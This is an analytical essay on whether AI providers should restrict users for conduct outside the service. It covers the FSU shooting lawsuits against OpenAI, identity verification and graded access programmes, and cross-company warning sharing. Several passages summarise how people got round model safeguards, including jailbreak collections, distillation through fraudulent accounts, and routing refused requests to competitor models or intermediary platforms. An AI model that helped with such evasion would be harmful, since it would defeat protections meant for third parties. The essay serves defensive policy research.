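In *Vandana Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Joshi alleges that ChatGPT identified Ikner's guns from photographs, told him that his Glock pistol had no safety, and explained how to load and operate a shotgun after he had parked near the student union. The shotgun failed to fire, and he used the pistol. News4JAX (2026) reported that her claims include negligent entrustment and failure to warn. She also faults ChatGPT for never flagging the exchanges for human review. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026)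 reported that a survivor, Reese Gourley, is also suing.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's case, arguing that it had no way of knowing what Ikner intended and that the law did not require it to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention*, an OpenAI spokesman said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal.

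Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) similarly says the questions were not obviously murderous. Joshi's lawyers reply that the conversations taken together would have alerted "any thinking human". Both could be accurate. A new gun owner might ask how to load a shotgun, but someone who read the whole history, including questions about how many deaths attract national news coverage, might still have been alarmed.

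OpenAI's defence is that it had no reason to know Ikner was dangerous and no duty to warn anyone. The first argument, if right, defeats both the entrustment claim and the claim that the company should have warned someone. If only the second is right, the entrustment claim could survive.

American law doesn't usually require people to warn a stranger about somebody else's plans. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim, because of their special relationship with the patient. In its motion to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's duty to warn, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI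 Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reported in December.

OpenAI may well be right that it has no duty to contact a victim, since it has hundreds of millions of users and no clinical training. But it could still be wrong to keep serving the person who threatens her. Warning her would require OpenAI to find a stranger and disclose a user's private conversations, whereas ending the user's access would only require it to stop providing a service.

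Joshi also disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The Florida Attorney General has brought a civil suit for the state, and prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading Ikner's chats. A federal judge has since sent the state's suit back to state court, Dickerson (2026) reported in September in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The ruling decided which court should hear the suit, but not what a provider owes to the victims of its users.

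If Doe's account is accurate, OpenAI would struggle to use the Florida defence against her, because after November 13 it had the user's name, the victim's name and a description of how he was using ChatGPT against her. In Florida, by contrast, Joshi has to show that OpenAI should have drawn the right conclusion from the chats themselves.

Companies do have a reason to avoid learning things if their responsibility depends on what they know. If a victim's email creates legal exposure, a provider may be tempted to hide the reporting address or leave the messages to junior support staff. To prevent this, a rule would have to treat the provider as knowing the contents of a credible report from the day it arrives. Doe has asked the court for a related injunction, which would require OpenAI to escalate credible reports of stalking promptly and to document its reasons before reversing a safety flag.

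### How Twitch and Discord wrote their rules

In April 2021, Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming site, announced a policy on severe misconduct outside its service. The previous summer, many women had accused streamers of harassment and assault. Twitch already considered outside behaviour when it was connected to an incident on the site. The new policy also let it ban people for certain offences that had no connection with Twitch.

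Twitch's list of those offences includes deadly violence, terrorist activity or recruitment, credible threats of mass violence, sexual assault, the sexual exploitation of children, threats against Twitch's staff or events, and membership in a known hate group.

Twitch said it would act only on evidence it could verify. It set up an email address for reports and hired a law firm experienced in investigating sexual assault to help. It also warned that these investigations would be slow, because it would often depend on the police or other companies for evidence. Twitch may spare or reinstate someone whose offence is long past and who has since been through rehabilitation, for example by serving a prison sentence.

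Discord, a messaging service built around user-run communities, adopted a looser rule in 2022. It may consider relevant behaviour elsewhere, such as membership of a hate group or acts of violence, when it assesses whether someone has broken particular guidelines. Unlike Twitch, which can ban a person for an outside offence alone, Discord uses outside conduct to interpret what the person does on Discord. This ties the decision more closely to behaviour on the service, but makes it harder for users to predict how much an outside fact will count.

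Both companies publish transparency reports that count their enforcement actions. These counts are little help in judging whether the rules work, because they can't show whether the people banned were dangerous or whether anyone was safer afterwards.

An AI provider could not simply copy Twitch's or Discord's policy. A streamer who assaults fans may have met them through Twitch, and extremists can recruit on Discord, so both companies can say they are protecting their other users. ChatGPT's users never meet, so OpenAI would have to justify a ban by the help its model might give the user. The link between the conduct and the service therefore matters much more for OpenAI than for Twitch.

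An AI provider would also need a different list of offences from Twitch's, which omits writing malware and trying to make chemical weapons. Those should worry an AI provider more than most of the offences on it. I would leave out membership of a hate group, because it is often lawful and is weak evidence of what a person will ask a chatbot to do. Banning people for it would also invite the complaints about punishing opinions that federal officials have already made against banks and payment companies.

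### A narrow rule

The most defensible rule is probably something like suspending a user for outside conduct only if the conduct is on a published list of serious offences, reliable evidence shows that the account holder committed it, and the provider has a specific reason to expect the user to seek the model's help with something similar.

The list of grounds for exclusion should be short. It might include terrorism, serious violence, stalking, the sexual exploitation of children, major computer crime and attempts to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Publishing it in advance would let users know which conduct could lead to exclusion, and would make it harder for a provider to add new grounds in response to bad press.

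A conviction is the best evidence, because a court has tested it. A protective order issued after both sides have spoken is also good, and so are messages the provider can authenticate itself. An accusation or a news story should be enough for the provider to review the account, but not to close it. The provider also has to match the evidence to the right account, which would often be difficult. Doe made the match easy by supplying the email address her ex-boyfriend used to write to OpenAI.

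To establish a link, the provider should be able to say what help it is worried about giving and why this person is likely to want it. It could do that for a convicted ransomware developer who wants to use a coding model, but not for someone convicted over a bar fight.

The worse the potential misuse, the less likely it should have to be to justify refusing access. A one in a hundred chance that a customer will seek help with a nerve agent is a strong reason to refuse the account, but the same chance that a customer will ask for an abusive letter is not, especially since the model may refuse to write it.

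C, the user who posts extremist material and asks about microbiology, would keep the account under this rule, because lawful posts are not on the list. Doe's ex-boyfriend would probably have lost his account in November, though OpenAI could have reached the same result under a use-only rule by reading his chats.

### Applying the rule to A

The case of A, whom prosecutors have charged with stalking but whose chats are innocuous, is much harder. Stalking is on the list, but the evidence is only a charge. If it is a felony charge, a judge or grand jury has usually found probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe that A committed the crime, but a conviction requires far stronger proof. The harmless chats are evidence against a link between the alleged stalking and A's use of the service, although A could have a second account.

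Whether to suspend A then depends largely on what prosecutors say A did. A chatbot would have been little help if A followed the victim home by car, but it could speed up much of the work if A set up false profiles, sent hundreds of messages and searched for the victim's new address. I think a provider could justify a temporary suspension in the second case, provided it had read the charging documents and had some evidence beyond the charge, such as the messages themselves. With only the charge, it should leave the account open and watch it more closely.

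Nearly every stalker contacts the victim, and a chatbot can write any message, so a careless reviewer could find a link in every stalking case. Requiring a link would then rule out no cases, and the provider would in effect be banning everyone accused of stalking.

Timing is a worse problem, because A's trial might be a year away and the victim may need protection now. A rule that required a conviction would also have failed to cover the man in Doe's case, since a court found him incompetent and then dismissed the charges because of the state's delay, before any jury had decided whether he was guilty. If the provider had to lift every suspension when charges ended, it would have restored his account on the day the court ordered his release.

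The provider would therefore need to understand why the charges ended. It should normally restore the account after an acquittal at a full trial, but a dismissal for delay doesn't show whether the person is dangerous. To tell these apart, someone has to read court documents and make a legal judgement, and defenders of a use-only rule doubt that providers can do this well.

Hiring outside investigators, as Twitch did, would help with this. But a chatbot company could receive far more reports than Twitch, mostly about private individuals whose cases no journalist has covered. If careful investigation were too expensive, the company would be tempted to suspend everyone who faces a charge or to ignore the reports.

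For most reports, reading the user's chats would be easier and would settle the matter, and a use-only rule already allows that. The narrow rule would change the result mainly for people with a serious record but nothing incriminating in their chats, such as someone trying to make a nerve agent who has just signed up.

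## The case for checking identity and grading access

A provider could let that customer open an account and withhold only help with dangerous chemistry. Under graded access, the capabilities a user gets depend on how well the provider has verified them. Anyone with an email address can use the ordinary model, which will explain a contract or a school chemistry lesson. Someone who wants help with dangerous work, such as writing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), must first show who they are and why they need it. Facts from outside the service then mostly determine how much access a person gets, and seldom exclude them entirely.

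If a provider reserves its most dangerous capabilities for people with a good reason to use them, applicants have to show that reason. The provider doesn't have to find evidence that someone is dangerous, as it would to ban them, and often there is none to find. It would probably turn away the would-be maker of a nerve agent even if nobody on its staff had heard of the conviction, because the applicant would have no laboratory or employer to vouch for them. Mistakes also do less harm, since a chemist wrongly refused can still use the ordinary model.

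All of this assumes that the ordinary model is safe to give to strangers. Providers may be able to restrict help with nerve agents and exploits, since few people have any reason to ask about them in detail. They can't do the same for stalking, because A would need only a model that can write messages and search the web, and no provider could reserve those abilities for people with credentials. Graded access would therefore have done little for Jane Doe.

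### What banks do

The usual template is know your customer (KYC), a set of banking rules under which a company verifies its customers' identities and assesses their risk. The table shows the steps American banks take and what a model provider might do instead.

| Step | A bank | A model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Asks for a name, date of birth, address and identification number | Asks for the same details instead of just an email address |
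| Verify | Checks them against a passport or a database | Checks a document and a live photograph |
| Screen | Compares the name with sanctions lists | Uses the same lists, and perhaps lists of convicted or banned people |
| Rate the risk | Asks what the account is for and looks harder at risky customers | Asks what the model is for and demands more evidence for riskier capabilities |
| Monitor | Looks for transactions that don't fit the customer | Looks for requests that don't fit the stated work |
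| Report | Tells the Treasury about suspicious transactions | Tells the police or another authority about serious threats |

A provider learns nothing from the first two steps about how a customer has behaved. But once it knows an account holder's legal name and date of birth, it has a much better chance of telling whether the defendant in a court file is the same person.

The company considers outside conduct when it screens customers and rates their risk. Screening against sanctions takes little judgement because the bank only has to match names against a government list, but rating risk takes much more. Banks often search the news for allegations about a risky customer, and may then watch the account more closely without closing it. A provider could treat A the same way.

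Of the banking rules, reporting has the weakest counterpart in AI. An American bank must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's financial crime unit and generally may not tell the customer. OpenAI and Anthropic largely decide for themselves when to call the police.

Banks also show how KYC can go wrong. When investigating a customer costs more than the account earns, a bank finds it cheapest to drop the customer and everyone who looks similar. A provider that earns $20 a month from a subscriber has little reason to pay for an investigator. Graded access reduces the damage because a user who fails the check keeps the ordinary service, but the provider may still refuse upgrades to whole groups whose applications are tedious to assess.

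### From data centres to chatbots

Early proposals to apply KYC to AI concerned computing power. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes Egan and Heim's argument that the US government should require companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI to know their customers. Their 2023 scheme would apply only to customers using more than a certain amount of computing power, so most people renting a server would notice nothing. Officials would adjust the threshold over time. Cloud companies would keep records on customers above it and report high-risk ones to the government. The scheme had one clear advantage over limits on the sale of AI chips, because a cloud company can stop serving a customer at any time.

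In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any who trained a large AI model that could be useful for cyberattacks. The reporting requirement came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, when the rule was still a proposal.

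None of the American, European and British computing thresholds that Ansari surveys creates a duty at the point where people use a finished model. KYC is harder to apply there than at the training stage. A company that trains a large model is a big customer with a long-running job, so its cloud provider can easily identify it. Requests to a finished model arrive in enormous numbers, and software generates many of them. If a homework app passes on questions from 100,000 pupils, the provider's customer is the app, and the provider doesn't know who the pupils are.

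In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes a design for the models themselves. The paper starts with a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could ask it in the same words, so a filter that reads only the words can't treat them differently. The model can consider what users say about themselves, but an attacker can lie. Refusing such questions frustrates researchers, but answering them lets an attacker get forbidden information by splitting the request into innocent-looking pieces.

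In Wybitul's system, experts divide a field into categories of knowledge and decide what a user must prove to get access to each one. In the pathogen biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, laboratory protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model begins an answer, the system classifies the answer and checks whether the user has the credentials for that category. If not, it can refuse and tell the user what to provide. In doubtful cases, it might allow the answer but log it for review.

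Wybitul considers three ways to sort the answers. A company could train separate models that lack the restricted knowledge. This would be very secure, but the company would have to maintain dozens of versions. It could confine each type of knowledge to a small module inside one model and monitor when the module switches on, though nobody had yet shown that this works. Or it could run a separate filter over the answers, which is practical today but less secure, because attackers can exploit the gap when the filter is less capable than the model it checks, as is sometimes the case.

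Wybitul argues that a provider can use this system to improve on current practice without reducing safety. If the provider requires credentials only for questions it would otherwise refuse, honest users keep their current access and can use credentials to get more. Wybitul acknowledges that this holds only if the credentials are hard to fake. An attacker who previously got a refusal could now get an answer with a stolen certificate.

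Restricting answers that people can already get puts a greater burden on users. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question related to pathogens would affect at most 0.85% of queries, which is comparable to the roughly 0.5% that one existing filter wrongly refuses. But the burden would fall mostly on people such as virologists, who might run into the restriction all day, while most users would never notice it.

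In cybersecurity, a strategy called differential access puts more emphasis on helping defenders. Its proponents worry that if a company keeps a powerful tool from everyone, attackers will eventually get something similar from an open-weight model or by theft, and defenders will be unprepared. They propose that developers promote low-risk tools widely, supply riskier ones to selected defenders, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few. Developers would consider both how much society depends on an organisation and whether it can handle the tool safely. People might depend heavily on a small hospital that can't handle the tool safely. In that case, a trusted operator could use the model to test the hospital's defences and share the findings but not the model.

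Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also recommends limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and particular uses. It presents this as one of several safeguards, along with training models to refuse harmful requests and monitoring what users do.

### Verification programmes in 2026

Anthropic now runs a system much like the ones these proposals describe. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has had three tiers since October, lets security professionals apply to have some of the filters on its models relaxed.

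Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Individuals can apply, including bug bounty hunters. They need a paid plan, a physical identity document and a description of their work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Red Team Access is for organisations that attack computer systems, with the owners' permission, to find weaknesses. Anthropic asks a testing firm for evidence such as a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a recent vulnerability. A small firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for a year, advertises its testing services, employs at least two certified testers and can supply a recent report, contract or client reference. No more than 75 people in an organisation can use this tier. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It has a limit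 of 25 people, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

Approved users must still follow the Usage Policy, and Anthropic forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier. It normally keeps these users' data to look for misuse. Anthropic also partly solves the problem of customers who have customers of their own. A security firm needs separate approval for each service it sells using this access, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let the firm's clients instruct the model directly.

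In an October version of the programme's page, Anthropic said it might refuse an organisation whose main business is outside defence or whose identity it cannot confirm. It also considers whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria mostly concern what an organisation is and whom it works for. They do not include a criminal record or a ban by another provider.

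Criminal records can still matter indirectly. Organisations that want either upper tier must attest that they run background checks. The employer therefore decides whether an old conviction should keep someone off the team, and Anthropic never has to see the record. This avoids some of the difficulty providers would have judging outside conduct, since an employer can interview the person and usually knows more about them. It also means Anthropic relies on the judgement of companies that want its product.

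A refused applicant keeps access to the ordinary models and can apply again after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a blog post critical of such restrictions, compares the programme with KYC. The post's closest parallel is the extra scrutiny that banks give high-risk customers. The comparison with bank monitoring is looser, because a bank looks for activity that is unusual for a given customer, whereas Anthropic's filters block types of work outside the user's tier.

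Biologists have fewer options. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the model is available only to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, and that the scientists apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program. R&D World reported that Anthropic developed this programme with the US government and first opened it by invitation to selected American organisations. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5.1, the same underlying model with restrictions. When a filter flagged a question about life sciences research, the system passed it to Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Wybitul considered this filtering approach the most practical.

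OpenAI has similar programmes. For its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it considers an applicant's biosafety measures, security and intended use. It then allows more detailed answers on topics with both harmful and harmless uses, but still blocks help with weapons. Applicants have to ask their account representative for a form, so someone with an ordinary subscription would have trouble starting an application. In April 2026, OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, AppSec Santa (2026) reported.

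AppSec Santa's newsletter reported that Claude blocked a request from its writer in the morning and that Anthropic granted the writer approval that afternoon. That delay is a minor inconvenience for an honest researcher. But a company can't learn much about a stranger in an afternoon, and a dishonest applicant with a plausible public record might also have been approved.

### How DNA suppliers check their customers

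Companies that make DNA to order have faced a version of this problem for much longer. A laboratory sends a supplier the sequence it wants, and the supplier mails back the DNA. Many suppliers compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens. If an order matches, they ask the customer for their identity, their workplace and the purpose of the DNA. As with graded access, customers face these questions only when they request something dangerous.

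The United States now has a national policy on this screening. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) advises research organisations to work out how the requirements may affect them before the purchasing deadlines. Purchasing rules put pressure on suppliers through their customers. The same approach could work for AI if governments and universities bought only from providers that verify users of their most dangerous capabilities.

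Screening works badly when suppliers are careless, because someone who wants to evade the checks needs only one careless supplier. In a 2024 test, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

A DNA company has an easier job than an AI provider in some ways. It can see exactly what the customer has ordered, and it has days to investigate before shipping. An AI provider has to guess the purpose of a question and reply within seconds, which is a good reason to verify people before they need the answer, as Anthropic does.

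### What C could ask

C, who posts extremist material and asks a chatbot about microbiology, would keep the account. C could ask how bacteria grow without giving a name, and the provider would have no reason to look for the posts. If C asked for a CRISPR protocol, a provider using Wybitul's example would request identification and keep a record. Details in the most sensitive category would require a biosafety certificate, which C probably would not have. Any other student without one would get the same refusal, whatever they had posted.

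The posts would matter only if C joined a laboratory and applied for access with its support. A reviewer who had seen them would then have to decide whether to count them against C. Lawful posts are poor grounds for closing an account, but a provider can reasonably set a higher standard when choosing the few people who will receive help with pathogens. If C had praised mass poisonings, most people would want the provider to refuse access. Support for an unpopular party should make no difference, but a provider that considers posts at all will be under pressure to treat the two alike.

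For the most dangerous knowledge, a provider could avoid some of these judgements by relying on existing clearances. US law bars certain people from possessing the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the FBI checks the names of those who want to work with them. The barred group includes anyone under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. If prosecutors had indicted A for felony stalking, A could not legally handle anthrax, even though the charge has nothing to do with biology. A provider that required this clearance would be acting on outside conduct, but under a standard Congress wrote and with facts the FBI had checked.

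Clearances don't reveal intentions, however. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He would have passed almost any credential check an AI company could devise, so a provider has to keep monitoring people after verifying them.

### People who pass or fail for the wrong reasons

The opposite worry is that dangerous people will pass the check with someone else's identity. To make this harder, Anthropic asks for a physical, government-issued document, refuses photocopies and screenshots, and warns that it may ask for a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. These measures should stop most people who have bought a scan of a stranger's passport, but not someone who pays a real person to sit in front of the camera.

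Organised users have more ways to hide who they are. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, one researcher used American servers and an automatically generated account to reach Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, some with ties to military institutions. An identity check might have caught the first researcher, but an intermediary like the platform can hide the person asking. Ansari concludes that the available controls on model use work only against users of low to medium capability. Verification is therefore probably more useful against a lone amateur than against a government laboratory.

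Some harmless people will fail identity checks. Anthropic does not accept expired documents, temporary paper ones or digital driving licences, and a refugee or someone whose wallet was recently stolen may have nothing else. They lose little if verification is only for dangerous capabilities. But Anthropic also says that users may be asked for identification as part of "routine platform integrity checks", which could reach people who want nothing dangerous. Frequent checks on ordinary users would weaken a provider's claim to be keeping ordinary access open.

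Stored documents are another risk. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users feared the company would keep their data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic answers that its contractor Persona holds the documents and selfies, and that Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, for example during an appeal. It does not train models on them, but it may have to disclose them in response to valid legal demands. Wybitul accepts that linking real names to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. A thief who obtained both would know who had asked about which diseases. (Whether that prospect deters lawful users is a separate question.)

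A provider could protect privacy better by letting a trusted outside body confirm that a user holds a biosafety certificate without passing on the user's name. But without the name, the provider couldn't check the user against court records or reports from victims, so greater privacy would make it harder to act on outside conduct. Anthropic already promises to use verification data only "to confirm who you are and not for any other purposes", and searching for a user's convictions would be hard to reconcile with that.

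Researchers who work outside institutions may have excellent identity documents but nobody to vouch for them. In cybersecurity, they can point to flaws they have found and published, and Anthropic admits them to its lowest tier. Independent biologists have no equally convenient public record. Even the discounted team plan in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, which is separate from access to restricted biology, requires a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit research institution. Wybitul suggests that providers manually approve people who can't get the usual certificates. This would help, but reviewers with no other evidence would still have to trust applicants' accounts of their own work.

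Genuine documents can also give a provider too little information. B, the banned malware writer, could show a second company a valid passport and truthfully describe some legitimate security work, and the company would still not learn of the ban.

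## The case for sharing warnings between companies

The second company would know about B's ban if the first had told it. Supporters of signal sharing think providers should routinely pass each other information about suspect accounts or people. A ban for serious misuse achieves little if the person can open an account with a competitor the same day. The competitor then has to discover the danger for itself, perhaps after somebody has been harmed.

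Some users already treat the providers as interchangeable. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), virologists in unsupported countries reached Claude through a platform whose developer had set it up to use a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic also found a Chinese studio running more than 20 deceptive dating apps. Claude played most of the supposed singles, another model drafted replies for paid human workers, and a third produced pictures. Claude's instructions read like an ordinary role-play request, so a reviewer who saw only those would have had trouble recognising the fraud.

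Companies can sometimes make these connections without a private channel. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links a propaganda operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI made the link by reading what Anthropic had published. But a company can't publish the name of every customer it bans, and few people would want it to.

### What a warning can contain

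The safest thing to share is a file's digital fingerprint, because it doesn't reveal who has the file. An innocent person is at risk mainly if they have the same file for a good reason, such as archiving terrorist videos as evidence of war crimes.

An attack pattern is a description of how someone misused a model, such as the wording that got past its safeguards. More innocent people will fit a pattern than will hold a particular file. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that rivals used when copying the company's models. The prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst, as thousands of honest customers might. It becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A company that received the wording without these numbers could end up investigating customers who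 only wanted help with data analysis.

Payment details, device identifiers and internet addresses often point to the wrong person. Students in a hall of residence may share an internet address, and a banned user may sell their laptop. Criminals also use stolen cards and stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a model. A provider that circulates the card number from a banned account may therefore be circulating a theft victim's details.

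Sharing a person's name is riskier than sharing a card or device identifier. A name alone will match many strangers. Adding a date of birth or passport number mostly solves that problem, but it makes a false accusation more harmful. The accusation then follows the accused person everywhere, because they can't replace their legal identity as easily as a card or laptop.

### How a match works

Lantern, a programme for fighting child sexual abuse online, shows how sharing can work. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched it in 2023, and by the end of 2025 it had 31 member companies, including three financial institutions. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes the process below.

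Suppose a streaming site finds that one of its users is coercing children. It deals with the account under its own rules. If it wants to warn other companies, a member of staff must first review the evidence. The site can then upload a username, link or fingerprint, with at least one label from a shared list of abuse types. The law and the site's published privacy terms must permit the disclosure, and the information must be necessary and proportionate.

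Another member searches its own service for the same username or link. If it finds a match, it has to investigate, and it may act only if the user has broken its rules. Lantern doesn't close accounts automatically. The member can then report what it found and comment on the quality of the warning.

In one case, a warning from Twitch led Meta to the Facebook account of a man who appeared to be exploiting several boys. Meta's investigators also found an Instagram account on which he posed as a teenage girl, and the company had evidence of its own before it acted. British police later arrested him, and a children's football academy removed him from its website.

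Members shared 983,602 signals in 2025. Only 6,941 (0.7%) were account information, and most of the rest were links and fingerprints. So even an established programme with a narrow purpose rarely shares account information.

Companies took action against at least 31,504 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern, compared with the 102,082 reported in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that Lantern became less useful, because companies report these results voluntarily and have been changing how they count them. Neither number shows how many of the accounts belonged to innocent people, and the Tech Coalition publishes no error rate. Members deleted 453 pieces of account information in 2025, but that total combines records that had expired with any that members should not have shared.

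Lantern's main protection is the second review, which depends on companies having enough staff. BSR, a consultancy commissioned by the Tech Coalition, warned in its *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment* that some smaller companies might not manage to check every signal by hand before acting. BSR also noted that offenders may gravitate towards smaller platforms, so the companies that most need warnings may be the least able to check them.

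Child abuse images are also an unusually easy case for sharing warnings, because possessing them is illegal for almost everyone. Security researchers keep malware for legitimate reasons, so the second company could infer much less about someone who has a file that B wrote.

### Terrorist videos, merchants and bank customers

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its members contribute digital fingerprints of terrorist material to a shared database, compare them with what users upload, and decide for themselves what to do about a match. The database held 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in 2024, according to GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025). Members also exchange information during attacks, under a procedure that GIFCT activated seven times in 2024 and, according to its *Our Impact in 2025*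 (2026), 14 times in 2025.

These numbers measure activity, and a large database could still contain many mistakes. A terrorism research consortium called START helped to draw up the recommendations in GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* for making the database more transparent and accurate. The definition of terrorist material is much more open to dispute than that of child abuse. Even when everyone agrees that a video is terrorist material, a news programme may have a good reason to show part of it. But a match normally puts only one post at risk, and the person who posted it can explain why they did.

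Mastercard's list of terminated merchants, called MATCH, is closer to a shared ban. A shop that wants to take card payments needs a bank or payment company to process them, and the processor must search the list before accepting the shop. If it later drops the shop for certain reasons, including excessive fraud and money laundering, it must add the shop and its principal owners to the list within days. Another of these reasons is an owner's conviction for fraud, which may have nothing to do with card payments.

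An entry stays on the list for five years. Mastercard doesn't check whether it is accurate, and the merchant usually has to persuade the processor that made the entry to remove it. Mastercard allows other processors to accept a listed merchant, but many refuse because they have little to gain from one more shop and may have to cover its losses. The list can therefore work as a ban, even though it is formally only a warning.

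Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001, lets American banks exchange information about customers they suspect of laundering money or financing terrorism. Each bank must first register with the Treasury's financial crime unit and check that the other has registered too. One bank might ask another about the source of a suspicious transfer, then use the answer to decide whether to keep the customer. The banks need not tell the customer, and the statute protects them from lawsuits over the disclosure if they follow the rules.

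Neither Mastercard nor the Treasury appears to publish how many people these systems wrongly exclude. The 314(b) model at least encourages banks to discuss a particular case, so the second bank can ask what the first saw, whereas a processor searching Mastercard's list gets little more than a reason code.

### What AI companies exchange now

AI companies already warn each other about some things, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In testimony to Congress, its director named six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The company that makes Grok is not among them, so a warning shared only between members would not reach it.

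The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers flaws in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The examples of threats include "potential threat actors", which might mean a hacking group, a company or a named person. But the Forum defines a threat as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. B used a model to write malware aimed at somebody else, so the agreement doesn't obviously cover B unless B also broke through the model's safeguards.

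The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 its members had exchanged information about security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). The Forum also planned to try sharing with other AI companies. It has not said whether members have exchanged information about individual users.

They have cooperated most visibly against companies that copy their models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The technique is legitimate, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI object to competitors using it secretly and on a huge scale. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three were using the Forum to help detect such copying.

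Anthropic's description of this work comes closest to involving named people. In February it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies had seen the same actors, which helped Anthropic decide who was responsible. Anthropic says it shared "technical indicators" with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities, but doesn't say whether these included the researchers' names.

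Companies also warn each other directly. Anthropic told the other AI developers about the dating apps that were using their models, and gave its findings on the virology platform to affected developers and to governments. After closing accounts involved in phishing, OpenAI passed indicators to "industry partners". Both companies were dealing with organised operations, and neither has published an account of a company telling its rivals that it has banned an ordinary subscriber.

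So most of B's case falls outside current practice. Competitors may find it easier to agree to share warnings about people copying their products than about people likely to harm strangers. The volume of bans is another obstacle. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, and nobody could have reviewed them properly if it had sent them all to its competitors.

### What happens when companies pool their mistakes

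Suppose five providers each judge the same 100 million harmless users. Each wrongly flags 0.1% of them, and their errors are independent of one another.

If the providers don't share bans, about 500,000 harmless people lose access to at least one service, but almost none lose all five. If each provider honours the others' bans, one mistaken flag is enough to shut a person out of all five. The chance that a harmless person escapes all five flags is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%, so the remaining 0.5%, who are the same 500,000 people, lose every service.

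The providers could instead require flags from two of them before all five exclude someone. Five providers form ten possible pairs, and the chance that both providers in a given pair wrongly flag the same person is 0.1% of 0.1%, or one in a million. About ten people in a million would then be wrongly excluded by all five, which is roughly 1,000 people in total instead of 500,000.

The stricter rule also misses more criminals. If each provider has an even chance of catching a criminal, at least one of the five will catch them 97% of the time, but two or more will do so only 81% of the time. The criminal also has to misuse a second service before the stricter rule takes effect. Most people don't use all five services, so the real figures would be lower under both rules.

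A more serious problem is that the figure of 1,000 assumes that providers make mistakes independently, when their mistakes would often have the same cause. If a crime novelist's murder plot triggers one company's classifier, it may well trigger another's. If one in ten people with a false flag received a second in this way, 50,000 people would be shut out instead of 1,000.

It is worse when one company copies another's decision. Suppose the first company wrongly concludes that B's code is malware and warns the second, which bans B on the strength of that warning. A third company now sees two bans but only one piece of evidence. If every warning were copied like this, the two-flag rule would protect nobody and the total would return to 500,000. The same happens when several companies rely on one newspaper article or police report.

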